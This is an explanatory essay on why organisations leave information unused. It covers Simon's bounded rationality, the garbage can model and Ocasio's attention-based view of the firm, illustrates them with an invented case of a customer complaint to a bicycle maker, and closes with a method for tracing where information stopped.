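# Why organisations leave information unused: the attention-based explanation and its application to AI output

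## Limited attention and the puzzle of unused information

The attention-based view of the firm is a management theory about why firms act as they do. William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) proposed that a firm's behaviour depends on how it channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention. The ideas behind the theory date from the 1940s. People act on the matters that reach them and hold their attention, and the firm's rules, roles, meetings and reports do much to determine which matters those are. The theory offers one explanation for a common failure, in which someone in an organisation had information that would have changed a decision, but nobody used it. When this happens because decision-makers' attention was elsewhere or had too much to cover, it can be called an attention-allocation failure, though Ocasio did not use the term. Such failures now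 also occur with AI systems, which produce findings, analyses and proposals faster than people can evaluate them.

Herbert Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1997; first edition 1947), a study of how administrators decide, gives an everyday example. Headquarters staff want employees in the field to change how they do some task. They draft a precisely worded bulletin, make the right number of copies and sort them correctly for delivery. The employees carry on as before. Simon thought this was so common that he said no plague had ever killed at the rate at which central-office communications die between the issuing office and any change in practice. He gave no count, so this is only an experienced observer's remark, but few people who have worked in a large office will find it strange.

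Employees ignore the bulletin, even though headquarters has already paid for it, because reading it takes time from a working day that is already full. Their choice would be puzzling if the information were truly free. In the standard theory of choice, free information never leaves a person worse off, since she can always disregard it, and it may leave her better off.

### Bounded rationality

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) listed what the classical model of choice demands of a person. She must know all the alternatives open to her, and know or be able to compute the consequences of each. She must also be certain how she will value those consequences, now and later, and be able to compare them on one consistent scale, however different they are. Nobody meets these demands. Simon's thesis of bounded rationality is that people choose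 with limited knowledge, computing power and attention, and so cannot consider every alternative and consequence.

Simon came to the idea while studying Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about the aims of the programme, and neither seemed to be trying to expand their own agency, yet they quarrelled continually over how to split the money between physical upkeep and play supervision. According to the economics Simon had read, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. He concluded that they couldn't, because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced and the two officials had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a grey city, and the other as a place where children played together under adult guidance.

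In papers published in 1955 and 1956, Simon described an alternative to optimising that he called satisficing. A person decides how good an option she can expect to find, looks at options as they turn up, and takes the first that meets that standard. The standard rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. This partly explains why information goes unused, because someone who stops at the first adequate option leaves the rest unexamined, sometimes including a better one. Stopping early is part of the method and makes it practical.

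Organisations matter in the theory because they narrow what their members have to consider. Simon observed that a fire chief could decide nothing if he had to weigh every decision against the whole range of human values, but that his task becomes more manageable if he need think only about fires. In his 1947 book, Simon wrote that organisations and institutions provide the "general stimuli and attention-directors" that channel their members' behaviour, along with the intermediate objectives that prompt them to act. Ocasio later used this sentence as the epigraph to his own paper. So when an employee attends to one thing and not another, the explanation may lie as much in her job description, her training or the reports she receives as in the employee herself.

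Simon recognised that, because of this narrowing, a person who identifies with a department will judge badly when something outside the department's concerns ought to count. In 1958, he and a colleague, Dearborn, found some evidence for this in data on how a group of businessmen had read the same written case about a company. Sales and accounting executives mostly identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives mostly identified a problem of internal organisation. The data became available by chance, and a classroom case is very different from a decision with money at stake. Still, every executive read the same case, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they knew different facts about the company.

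### Abundant information, scarce attention

In a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", Simon argued that more information makes attention scarcer. Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints the central passages. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and the neighbourhood was now rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce. Whether there are many rabbits or few depends on how much food they have. Just as rabbits eat lettuce, information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon also concluded that where information is plentiful, the recipient bears most of its cost. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The result usually alarmed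 them, but they did not cancel their subscriptions.

His example of what goes wrong when planners overlook this is a foreign ministry, in a passage quoted by Caulfield (2018) in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*. The ministry's teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches in busy periods, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who had to read the dispatches, including the foreign minister, could cope with the larger volume. The dispatches then waited on desks instead of at the machines. This backlog may also have been harder to notice than the earlier one, because a pile of unread paper looks much like a pile of read paper.

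Simon concluded from this that any new computer system or organisational unit that handles information reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more of what other people used to receive than it puts out. Suppose twenty managers each spend an hour a week on branch reports, and a new unit reads the reports for them and sends each manager a ten-minute digest instead. Together the managers save nearly seventeen hours a week. If they still receive the reports and read both, they lose more than three hours, however good the digest is. According to *Information and Attention*, which quotes the passage at length, Simon thought that designers usually start by asking what information a system will supply, when they should first ask how much it will keep away from other people. A system can keep information away by storing material that others would otherwise have had to receive,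 or by turning its input into output that takes less time to absorb.

This test is good but uncomfortable, because a system that withholds information will eventually withhold something that mattered. Nobody can check every omission without doing the reading that the system was meant to save. Karl Deutsch spoke on the same panel in 1971. Caulfield reports that he wanted organisations to accept some redundancy and a less hierarchical flow of information, so that no single bottleneck could eliminate a relevant item. Redundancy takes up attention, which Simon hoped to save. How much attention to devote to guarding against a bad filter depends on how much harm a missed item would do, and no general principle settles that.

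Practice lagged behind the argument. In a commentary for the 1997 edition, Simon judged the early generations of management information systems "something less than a great success". He wrote that computers had multiplied the information one person could spread around an organisation but had not given anyone more time to absorb it.

### Routines and garbage cans

Simon's account covered both the limited mind and the organisation that directs it. Later researchers developed the idea in separate directions. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* traces the main line through two books, one by James March and Simon (1958) and one by Richard Cyert and March (1963). In the first, earlier decisions set the frame for later ones, and the division of labour gives each member a task small enough for one person's attention. Cyert and March added that the groups within a firm want incompatible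 things, and that managers cope by attending to their demands one at a time. For example, managers smooth production first and satisfy customers afterwards, so they never have to face the conflicting demands together.

In this tradition, much of what people notice follows from routine. A routine sets in advance which signals someone watches for and how she responds to them. This saves a great deal of thought, but it also means that nobody is assigned to read information that no routine calls for. Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, held an extreme version of this view. He argued that organisations act unreflectively most of the time and alter their programmes of behaviour mainly in small steps that make sense to top managers, so they change too little.

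Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, studied organisations in which routine explains rather little. These "organised anarchies", of which universities were the main example, have inconsistent goals, methods that their own members do not understand, and participants who come and go. The model treats each occasion for a decision as a bin into which people throw the problems and solutions they have to hand. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice arrive more or less independently, so a committee's decision depends heavily on what is in the bin at the time. A solution may come before its problem, as when somebody has a computer and looks for a use for it.

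They simulated this with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. In each period, a decision-maker puts energy into whichever open choice is closest to completion, and problems are attached to choices by the same rule. A choice is made once the energy put into it meets the requirements of all the problems attached to it. This can happen in three ways. The participants may work through the problems (resolution). They may decide quickly, while the problems are attached to other choices (oversight). Or the problems may move to a more attractive choice, which makes the original decision easy but means it solves none of them (flight).

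Cohen and colleagues ran 324 variations of their simulation. On average, only one choice in ten went unmade, yet 12.3 of the twenty problems were still unsolved at the end. Resolution accounted for 40 per cent of choices, and flight and oversight for the rest. In principle, the participants always had enough energy to solve every problem. They had 66 units of effective energy over a full run, and the problems needed 22 units in total under a light load, 44 under a moderate one and 66 under a heavy one. Problems went unsolved because energy and problems did not meet at the right choice at the right time. If real organisations work at all like this, counting the hours people have available will not show whether they can deal with what they know. However, the figures do not estimate what happens in a firm, because a simulation can only draw out its own assumptions, and Cohen and colleagues based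 theirs largely on seven studies of universities.

Simon had treated attention as a matter of both minds and structure, but Ocasio thought that two groups of Simon's successors had greatly played down, if not lost, the way an organisation's social structure steers attention. One group had kept bounded rationality and routines, and the other had kept the loose and shifting connections. This criticism is somewhat harsh. March and Simon did suggest, as Jonaityte and Warglien point out, that the layout of communication channels affects which stimuli reach which people. The 1972 simulation also varied the rules about which problems could reach which choices, and this changed the results considerably. When each problem had access to only one choice, 58 per cent of choices resolved problems, compared with 26 per cent when any problem could attach to any choice.

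Ocasio's criticism is more accurate about the other half, the individual mind. A participant in the simulation has a quantity of energy and a list of choices he may work on, but he can't overlook or misread a problem. Ocasio acknowledged in a footnote that March and Johan Olsen's 1976 book on the garbage can had guided him and had given rules and structure an independent role, but he found no account of individual attention there either. His own theory recombines the two halves using three principles, one each for the individual, the immediate situation and the organisation.

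### Four states of information

These writers are all concerned with information that has no effect, which can happen in several ways. Deutsch divided attention into a series of operations, which Caulfield lists as recognising that something deserves notice, tracking it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying out the response, and learning from the result. A message can be lost at any of these steps, and the failures all look alike to an observer at headquarters because employees in the field keep working as before.

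The information may have been absent, either because headquarters never wrote the bulletin or because nobody had discovered the fact it would have contained. People often say afterwards that a warning was ignored in such cases, even though none existed. Someone may be to blame for not looking for the information, but better handling of existing reports would not have helped.

The information may have been present but unseen, like a bulletin left in its compartment. It matters who has not seen it, since an engineer may know something the board does not. Such cases are not always failures. If Simon was right, a well-designed system keeps most information away from most people, and it will occasionally filter out something important. It is fair to judge the filtering rule by whether it was sensible given what its designers knew, and a single bad miss does not settle that.

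The information may have been seen but not acted on. This state has the most varied causes. Urgent work may have crowded the information out. A later text by Simon, excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*, describes how everyday pressures and crises drive out planning. Or some part of the organisation may have recognised and accepted the problem, but nobody considered it relevant to any decision then on the table. Cohen and colleagues called this "problem latency". Limited attention could plausibly explain both cases. But the reader of the bulletin may equally have lacked the authority, the money or any reason of her own to change anything. She may have judged that the matter wasn't worth looking into, which economists call rational inattention, or have known that headquarters gathered the information only for show.

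Finally, people may have considered the information and rejected it. An employee who reads the bulletin, thinks about the new procedure and concludes that it won't work in her district has used the information, even if she has misjudged the procedure.

This boundary is less firm than it looks because it depends on how broadly "attention" is defined. Some psychologists confine it to the first stage of perception. Ocasio defined it more broadly, as the noticing, encoding, interpreting and focusing of time and effort on issues and answers. Issues are the categories through which people make sense of events, and answers are the courses of action open to them. The sales executive who read a whole case and saw only a sales problem had a limitation of attention by Ocasio's definition. Under the narrower definition, he attended to the case and then misjudged it. The Milwaukee officials are difficult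 to place for the same reason. Each knew what the other wanted and kept refusing it, which looks like considered rejection, but they also saw the playground differently.

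## Ocasio's model, step by step

Ocasio deliberately defined attention broadly. In a footnote, he sided with the psychologist David LaBerge, who treated encoding information as part of attending to it. He interpreted Simon and the organisation theorist Karl Weick as holding the same view, though neither had discussed encoding directly. The definition also covers answers as well as issues, so a manager who has thought hard about a fault, but never about the repair that would fix it, has attended only to the issue.

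This breadth risks making the explanation circular. Noticing a letter, classifying it, working out what it means and spending a week on it are different activities, and any of them can go wrong. If they all count as attention, almost any failure to use information can be described as a failure of attention. Ocasio wrote that failures of adaptation are failures to attend successfully to the relevant issues and answers, which leaves little room for other causes. The theory is more useful to someone who specifies which activity failed, and where.

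### Three principles and their evidence

Ocasio built the theory on three principles and took the support for each from a different kind of research.

*Focus of attention* is the principle that people attend to only a few issues and answers at a time, and that what they do depends on which ones. It is supported by research in neuroscience and laboratory psychology. LaBerge had described how, when a person concentrates on one object among several, activity in the cortical neurons coding for that object rises above activity in those coding for the others. Concentration makes the chosen object easier to perceive and act on, and anything else harder. In experiments on visual perception published in 1977, Shiffrin and Schneider distinguished controlled processing, which a person directs and which uses up her capacity, from automatic processing, which develops through long practice and runs without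 her direction. For example, a learner driver thinks about every gear change, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. The limit on attention therefore applies mainly to work that isn't routine. A company can process thousands of standard orders a day with little conscious thought and still struggle to consider two unfamiliar problems in one afternoon. However, people find automatic responses hard to alter or suppress.

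*Situated attention* is the principle that what people focus on depends on their situation. Ocasio claimed that people attend and behave consistently more because their situations are alike than because of their own characteristics. His main evidence was a series of field experiments on littering, reported in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). The paper argued that social norms do affect what people do, although earlier research had given mixed results. In places such as public parks and parking garages, the researchers varied how much litter was on the ground and how it was arranged, whether an accomplice littered in front of the subject, and what nearby signs told people to do.

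People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. They littered even less when there was a single piece of litter on the ground, or when the litter lay along the kerb as if swept there. They also littered less after watching the accomplice drop something in an otherwise clean place, whereas simple imitation would have made them litter more. Cialdini's explanation was that seeing someone break the norm drew people's attention to it.

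Part of this evidence now looks less secure. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues. They again found that clean or dirty surroundings affected littering, but also that a single piece of litter could lead people to break the norm. Imitation could also explain the effect of the surroundings. The original single-litter result was among those that pointed specifically to attention, so Ocasio's case is weaker than it appeared in 1997. The experiments also differ from decisions in organisations, because someone deciding whether to litter has no colleagues to persuade and no salary at stake.

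*Structural distribution of attention* is the principle that the organisation determines which situations its members face. Its rules, resources and social relationships direct particular issues, answers and people to particular meetings and reports. Ocasio based this principle on close studies of organisations at work. Simon had observed that a company's major decisions often developed out of many smaller decisions by individuals and committees, rather than coming from a single officer or board. Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment in a large, diversified American firm followed proposals through an initiating, an integrating and a corporate stage, and found that managers at each stage defined the situation differently. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied ship navigation, in which crew members with different instruments each carry out part of a computation. Ocasio concluded from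 such work that a firm's attention is spread over many local procedures, each with its own focus, rather than being the activity of one collective mind.

Ocasio was reinterpreting the findings of Bower, who had not set out to test a theory of attention. None of these researchers tested the three principles in combination. Ocasio himself described his contribution as a new arrangement of existing components, many of which strategy researchers already accepted.

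### A complaint arrives

The model has six components: the environment of decision, the repertoire of issues and answers, the channels, the attention structures, the decision-makers, and the resulting organisational moves. Ocasio connected them with twelve mechanisms.

Suppose a company makes electric bicycles. In November, a courier who has bought four of them over six years writes to say that the motor cuts out on wet mornings. She has found that a smear of grease on the battery connector prevents this, and suggests fitting a rubber seal. She is right. Water is getting into the connector, a seal would cost 40 pence per bicycle, and in three weeks the company will order 30,000 connectors for next year's model.

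Two of the mechanisms have operated for years before she writes. In the first, the market and the law have shaped the company's rules, resources and relationships. Buyers compare prices, so the company promotes managers who keep costs down, and the law requires it to record injuries but not breakdowns. In the second, the industry and the wider culture have supplied most of the categories and remedies that staff use to think about problems. Ocasio borrowed the sociologist Ann Swidler's phrase "tool kit" for this repertoire. People in the bicycle trade talk about warranty claims, user error and safety defects, and they know how to issue a refund, a recall or an advice leaflet. They have no ready category for a customer who has correctly diagnosed a design fault.

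The letter now reaches the company as a stimulus. That same week, the company receives 300 other messages, a supplier raises its prices and a rival launches a product. Ocasio called the environment of decision infinitely complex. If he was right, everyone has to be selective, however conscientious they are.

The courier's letter may be less likely than average to get attention, because it suggests an improvement and comes from a long-term customer. *The attention-based view*, Brielmaier and Friesl's (2022) review of research on the theory, describes a 2021 study by von Janda and colleagues, who found that firms were less likely to attend to complaints that contained an idea for improvement than to those without one, and less likely to attend to long-term customers than to first-time ones. Complaints also compete with each other for attention. In a study of Californian nursing homes, Desai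 (2010) found that complaints about one matter, such as the shift plan, lost attention when complaints came in about another, such as violations of patients' rights.

Issues and answers exist in people's heads, but also in forms, databases, documents, floor plans and office stories. Ocasio called this their embodiment, and thought it made some issues come to mind more easily than others. At the bicycle company, a customer-service agent opens a complaint form with menu entries for motor, battery, brakes, delivery and "other". He selects "battery" and pastes the remarks about grease and a seal into a comments box. The monthly report counts the menu entries but omits the comments, so the letter becomes one of 41 battery complaints and nobody reads the sentence that could have changed the design.

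### The four attention structures

Where the complaint goes next, and how seriously people take it there, depends on the attention structures. Ocasio divided these into rules of the game, players, structural positions and resources.

The rules of the game are principles about how to do the work and how to get on in the company. Most are unwritten, and they may contradict each other. Ocasio's example is Microsoft's response to Netscape, whose early success with its Internet platform threatened Microsoft. Bill Gates had written in 1995 that Microsoft's biggest challenge was to be the first company in its industry to succeed through successive shifts in the dominant technology. Ocasio thought Microsoft put much of its effort into the Internet because of this rule and the warning from IBM's misjudgement of the personal computer. The rule comes from Gates's own book, so he may have stated it partly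 to justify a strategy he already favoured. At the bicycle company, the handbook puts quality before everything else, but everyone knows that managers who delay a launch do not get promoted.

Players are people or groups with enough influence to shape what others attend to, even when they are absent. A chief executive does not attend the board committee that sets his pay, but his power over the board may affect what its members consider. Important customers, unions, financial analysts and the business press can also be players. Ocasio warned that players do not always bring change or improve performance, because they often become committed to the existing strategy. The bicycle company's founder has not attended a quality meeting for years, yet his belief that customers care most about weight still influences every discussion of a new part.

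Structural positions are the roles created by the division of labour and the relationships between them. They allow a specialist to concentrate on some problems and ignore others, and they provide a hierarchy for settling the conflicts that result. Resources are the people, equipment, technology and money available. Ocasio separated resources from answers because an answer is only an idea about what to do. Managers may consider an answer they have seen at a rival firm, but they need to find the resources to carry it out.

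Together these structures affect the complaint in three ways. They give issues and answers different values. At the bicycle company, injuries matter most, followed by the launch date, and breakdowns matter much less. Familiar answers also have an advantage over unfamiliar ones, and Ocasio thought this biased firms towards developing what they already had. For example, the company has a template for leaflets but no supplier of seals.

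The structures also create the channels and determine what goes into them. An injury report reaches the chief engineer the same day. Other complaints go into the monthly report for discussion at a quality meeting. A separate purchasing review will order the connectors. Its members never see complaints, so they will hear about the leak only if the quality meeting approves a design change.

Finally, the structures give people interests and identities. The customer-service manager's bonus depends on how quickly her team closes complaints, so she regards a complaint as finished once the customer has a reply. The head of production's bonus depends on the launch date. The letter can therefore go unused even if both work hard and in good faith at the jobs the company gave them.

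### The meeting and the move

Ocasio's channels exist at a particular place and time, and include informal conversations as well as official meetings, reports and procedures. Following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, he gave them spatial, temporal and procedural dimensions. For a committee, the spatial dimension includes the location, the seating and the documents on the table. The temporal dimension includes the length of the meeting and how close it is to other meetings. The procedural dimension includes the agenda, the voting rules and the members' understanding of their duties. These details affect which issues and answers are available to the members and which stand out. Ocasio suggested that a committee is likely to think more about production when it meets in a factory than when it meets at headquarters, and that firms often go off-site when they want new ideas.

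The quality meeting takes place at head office from two until three on a Thursday. The complaints report is the last of six items. The first five take 54 minutes, which leaves six minutes for the report. The members have a slide with a bar chart on it, but no bicycle to examine.

Who takes part matters as much as where and when they meet, because people bring different knowledge, interests and possible answers. Other channels also take up their time. The engineer who designed the connector was there at two o'clock but left at quarter to three for a call about the launch.

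The remaining members now do what Ocasio, following Weick, called enacting the environment. They select some features of what is happening and construct from them the situation they will respond to. The slide shows 41 battery complaints in a cold month. Somebody correctly points out that batteries perform poorly in the cold, and the others agree. They now see the problem as customers keeping their batteries in unheated sheds. This is a reasonable interpretation of the slide, but nobody in the room has read the courier's comments.

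They choose among the answers this interpretation suggests, and approve a leaflet about looking after a battery in winter. This approval is an organisational move. Ocasio preferred "move" to "decision" because it covers both the plan and the actions that follow, and because the effect of a move depends on the order and timing of other moves. Someone must still write the leaflet, print it and pack it with the bicycles, and these are further moves.

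Each move becomes part of the environment for later ones. Customer-service agents now have a standard reply to battery complaints, and they record each case as "customer advised" instead of "battery". The January report shows fewer battery complaints, so the committee believes the leaflet has worked. Meanwhile, the company has ordered 30,000 connectors without seals through its purchasing review. It is now less likely to discover the leak than in November, although it has received more evidence of it.

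### How much a small change matters

Now suppose the complaints report is first on the agenda. The connector's designer is still in the room, and there is time to talk. When someone mentions the cold, she asks whether the motors failed on cold days or wet ones. Nobody knows, so they open the database, find the courier's comments and approve a seal. The company has the same people and information as before. Ocasio held that such small differences in a channel's place, timing or procedure may significantly change what a firm does. Timing also matters in the garbage can model, but Ocasio adds the effect on what individuals notice and think.

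Changing the agenda would not always be enough. If the head of production dominates the meeting and nobody dares to change the launch date, the members may discuss the connector for half an hour and still choose the leaflet. A change earlier in the process could also make the agenda irrelevant. If the courier had mentioned that the motor cut out as she was crossing in front of a bus, the agent might have classed her letter as a safety report, and the chief engineer would have received it that afternoon.

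An invented case can only show what the theory implies, and there is little direct evidence about real meetings. Brielmaier and Friesl began with 1,425 articles that cited Ocasio's paper and narrowed them to 173 in leading journals that made real use of the theory. They found plenty of work on how attention affects performance and how structures direct it. But situated attention, which they regard as Ocasio's central contribution, "has hardly attracted any scholarly attention". Among the studies they grouped under particular situations, they named only one that explicitly considered what influences an individual's attention in the immediate situation. That study, Stanko and Beckman (2015), examined how the US Navy kept its members' attention on work when they could use communication technology for private purposes. Brielmaier and Friesl list whether it matters if an issue comes up at the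 beginning or the end of a meeting as a question for future research.

Their search covered only highly rated journals and articles with a form of the word "attention" in the title, abstract or keywords, so they may have missed relevant work. Psychologists and researchers who study meetings may also have studied the same thing without citing Ocasio. Still, the gap affects how to interpret existing studies. For example, Fu and colleagues (2020) found that large American firms with a chief sustainability officer did better on measures of social performance. The officer may raise such issues in meetings, leading other executives to attend to them. Or the firm may already have become more interested in social responsibility, which led it both to appoint the officer and to improve its performance. Brielmaier and Friesl pointed out that researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations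 using data about whole organisations. They would have to examine what happens in the meetings themselves.

### Why ignoring things can help

Ocasio thought earlier writers on bounded rationality had dwelt too much on what selective attention prevents. Concentrating on a few things also allows people to perceive them more accurately, respond faster and keep working on them for longer. A firm that wants to carry out a difficult strategy needs all three. Selective attention also helps people prepare, because someone who expects a particular signal recognises it more quickly and reliably. The bicycle company's chief engineer, who is always watching for injuries, will rarely miss a report of one.

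The committee was therefore not necessarily wrong to leave only six minutes for complaints. If it had spent 35 minutes on a brake cable that could snap, most people would have wanted the members to finish that discussion, even if some connectors got wet as a result. A fair criticism would have to compare the leak with whatever they attended to instead. In Ocasio's view, selective attention helps or harms a firm depending on whether it fits the opportunities and constraints the firm faces. This is sensible, but people can often judge the fit only in hindsight.

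Some of the studies that Brielmaier and Friesl reviewed show that attention to one matter can advance it but leave less attention for others. Eggers and Kaplan (2009) found that firms entered a new technology sooner when their chief executives paid more attention to it. Yu and colleagues (2005) followed a healthcare merger for eight years and found that integrating the organisations drew top managers' attention away from patient care. Bouquet and colleagues (2009) found that multinationals performed better as headquarters executives paid more attention to international matters, but only up to a point. Beyond that point performance fell, presumably because other matters suffered.

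Nobody has found a general rule for the right balance. Li and colleagues (2013) found that firms introduced more new products when top managers searched unfamiliar and varied sources, as expected, but fewer when they searched those sources intensively, contrary to what the researchers expected. Eklund and Mannor (2021) found that broad attention was associated with better performance than narrow attention where opportunities were weak, but not where they were strong. These findings are mostly correlations across firms, too crude to determine how long a particular committee should spend on its complaints.

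### The limits Ocasio admitted

Ocasio presented the model as an initial formulation. He acknowledged that each mechanism was very general, that the whole model was highly abstract, and that readers need a lot of attention to follow it because they have to keep in mind many ideas from different fields. He also left several of the links undeveloped. For example, he named the spatial, temporal and procedural dimensions of a channel but offered no theory of how they combine. A reader can therefore use the model to list what might have affected the quality meeting, but not to calculate how much each factor mattered.

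Ocasio considered it an advantage that the model could explain both why firms change and why they fail to. Theories that assume rational choice, or that the environment determines what firms do, tend to explain only one. But a theory that can explain either outcome needs to specify in advance which to expect, and the 1997 model rarely does. He left that to later research, for which he suggested methods including ethnography, field experiments and computer simulation.

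The model is also limited in scope. It may help explain why two firms differ at a given moment, but Ocasio wrote that it could not explain why such differences persist under competitive pressure, or where a firm's competitive advantage comes from. If a rival can copy the bicycle company's improved agenda next month, the improvement gives no lasting lead. Ocasio thought researchers would have to combine his theory with accounts of firms' resources and the industries they compete in to explain lasting leads.

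### Varieties of attention and the role of communication

Later work revised several parts of the theory, beginning with the term "attention" itself. In *Attention to Attention* (2011), Ocasio accepted that researchers had been using the word for different things. Neuroscientists distinguish selective attention, executive attention and vigilance, and he drew on their work to separate three kinds of attention in organisations. Attentional perspective is the existing, top-down outlook that leads people to look for some things and not others. Attentional engagement is sustained thinking about an issue, which combines that outlook with responses to new stimuli. Attentional selection is the outcome, meaning whatever ends up receiving attention.

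These distinctions make the 1997 definition somewhat less vague. At the bicycle company, the founder's conviction that weight is what sells is an example of perspective. The designer's questions about wet and cold days are engagement, and the committee's attention to cold sheds rather than the connector is selection. A shortage of engagement calls for a different remedy than a mistaken perspective, since an extra hour of discussion may do little for people who are already sure what the problem is.

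Another revision concerned the role of communication. Most researchers using the theory had treated channels as "pipes and prisms" through which information flowed. In *Communication and attention dynamics*, Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara (2018) argued that this view suited gradual adjustment better than radical change, in which a firm has to rethink its agenda and its attention structures. They wanted researchers to examine how people's communication changes what others attend to, and proposed four areas of study: the practices that govern discussion, such as taking turns and voting; the vocabulary available; the rhetorical tactics people use to promote an issue; and the way conversations and documents build on each other across a firm. They also conceded that the original theory had implicitly treated power as fixed, and so could not explain how someone with little power might get an issue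 onto the agenda.

Vocabulary shows most clearly what this adds. Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara claimed that having a shared word for something makes people more likely to think of it, not that they cannot think of it otherwise. They cited earlier research on how the language of managers and engineers at NASA affected their attention to risk before the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. They also cited a study of Intel, whose managers began to describe the company as an "industry enabler" as it moved towards building a platform for other firms. It is hard to tell from such histories whether the new words changed the strategy or the managers adopted them because they had already changed it. In the bicycle case, however, the complaint might well have received more than six minutes if it had been described as "loss of power in traffic" instead of "battery".

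### Looser hierarchies and the quality of attention

The 1997 model assumed a large corporation of the kind described by the historian Alfred Chandler, with separate divisions, a clear hierarchy and a headquarters that brought everything together. Ocasio explained this in Ocasio, Yakis-Douglas and colleagues' *It's a Different World* (2023), a dialogue among seven scholars. Many firms have since become less hierarchical. Messages travel upwards and sideways as well as down, and suppliers, partners and users of social media can influence what managers attend to. Ocasio thought that the cognitive limits on attention were biological and constant, but that the ways of getting around them depended on the technology and organisation of the time. He cited Motorola and Nokia as firms whose older channels did not let them coordinate attention across divisions or levels when Apple became a threat.

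In the same dialogue, Claus Rerup criticised the original theory's emphasis on chief executives and top managers. He thought it might have led researchers to neglect Ocasio's own principle that attention is distributed throughout the firm. There is some evidence that people lower down can reshape channels as well as use them. Plotnikova and colleagues (2024) studied the telecommunications company Ericsson before and after a large restructuring. They described employees selectively reviving channels that the restructuring had disrupted and combining old channels with new elements.

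Richard Whittington argued in the dialogue that the quality of attention now matters more than the quantity. The corporation Chandler described had dealt with limited attention by reducing how much information reached the top. Divisions handled daily operations and sent headquarters periodic financial reports, which left top managers free to think about strategy. Whittington thought this worked less well once employees deep inside the firm held much of the strategically valuable knowledge, because top managers would not know where to look for it or how to interpret it.

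Whittington describes the quality of attention with three terms from Rerup's 2009 study of the pharmaceutical company Novo Nordisk. Stability is the capacity to keep attending to an issue over time. Vividness combines rich detail with a broad view. Coherence means that people in different parts and levels of the organisation attend to the same issue in a compatible way. The bicycle company does poorly on all three. The committee drops the subject after one meeting, a bar chart has replaced the courier's description, and customer service, design and purchasing each deal with a different piece of the problem. Making the meeting ten minutes longer would not necessarily correct any of these problems.

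In *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues (2024) introduced a special issue of eight articles on the theory. Ocasio was one of the editors. They stated that a firm's behaviour depends on how attention varies along several dimensions, which some writers call its quality, and that the theory is not about a fixed quantity of attention. In one of the articles, Mack, Cho and Yi examined American banks from 2002 to 2010, a period that included the mortgage crisis. Banks whose top managers gave the relevant issues both highly focused and highly consistent attention were better able to break with established practice and reduce their exposure to property loans. The data included transcripts of the managers' calls with investors, which are only an indirect guide to what the managers were thinking about.

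The editors qualify this claim in a footnote. A person doing non-routine work can attend to only so much at once. An organisation can partly overcome this limit by distributing attention among people and channels, so its total capacity is neither fixed nor infinite. The editors therefore called the contrast between quantity and quality "evocative but potentially quite misleading". Their caution seems right, because attending well takes time. Someone who reads all 41 battery complaints will understand them far better than someone who looks at the chart, but the reading takes an afternoon, and other work will have to wait.

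## Tracing where information stopped

After a failure, an investigator has documents, other people's memories and a strong sense of what should have happened. Ocasio's model can still guide her, because it connects events to organisational moves through channels and attention structures. Following those connections in order, she establishes what people knew, which channels the information could have entered, how far it got, what happened to it there, and what the organisation did instead. Ocasio did not write this procedure, but each step corresponds to a component of his model.

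### From the first report to the move

She begins by writing down what the information was, who had it, and on what date. The best evidence is records from the time, such as the original letter, message logs and database entries with their creation dates. Interviews come second, because people who know the outcome tend to remember earlier events differently. For the bicycle company, she would write that in November one customer-service agent had a courier's statement that grease on the battery connector stopped the motor cutting out. She should not write that the company knew its connectors leaked, because the agent had only one customer's account of a fix that nobody had tested.

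Then she lists the channels this information could have entered before the decision. She can find the official ones in meeting calendars, distribution lists and written procedures. She has to ask people about the rest, because Ocasio counted informal conversations as channels and no chart shows who talks informally with the connector's designer. For each channel, she notes when it last met before the decision and what it took to get an item onto the agenda. The bicycle company had injury reports to the chief engineer, the monthly complaints report, the quality meeting and the purchasing review. An easy mistake is to include a channel that would have been ideal but that nobody at the time had reason to use for a battery complaint.

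The next task is to find the last channel the information reached, using agendas, attachments, minutes and access logs. This requires following the content, because a document often travels further than the important fact in it. The courier's letter reached the quality meeting as one of 41 complaints in a bar chart, but her remark about grease got no further than a comments box. Someone who traced only the letter would conclude that the committee had received the information and ignored it, and might recommend a more diligent committee. Tracing the remark would lead them to examine the complaint form instead. Logs and minutes can also mislead, since people open attachments without reading them and a secretary may leave out a subject that seemed minor.

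Sometimes information did not stop at a single point. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Information Failures and Organizational Disasters* gives the example of the Firestone tyres recalled from drivers of Ford Explorers, where no one in an organisation had enough of the information to see the whole situation. An investigator then has to trace each piece separately and ask where any two of them could have been brought together.

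Once she knows where the information stopped, she finds out who took part, what else needed their time and how they valued the item. Attendance lists, the order and length of the agenda, and the participants' calendars for that week help with the first two. For the quality meeting, they would show that five other items took 54 minutes and that the designer left at quarter to three. To learn how the participants valued the item, she can look at severity codes, bonus rules and how they treated similar items in earlier months. These are better evidence than what anyone later says about how seriously they took it. The usual error is to examine only the neglected item and ignore what else took up the participants' time.

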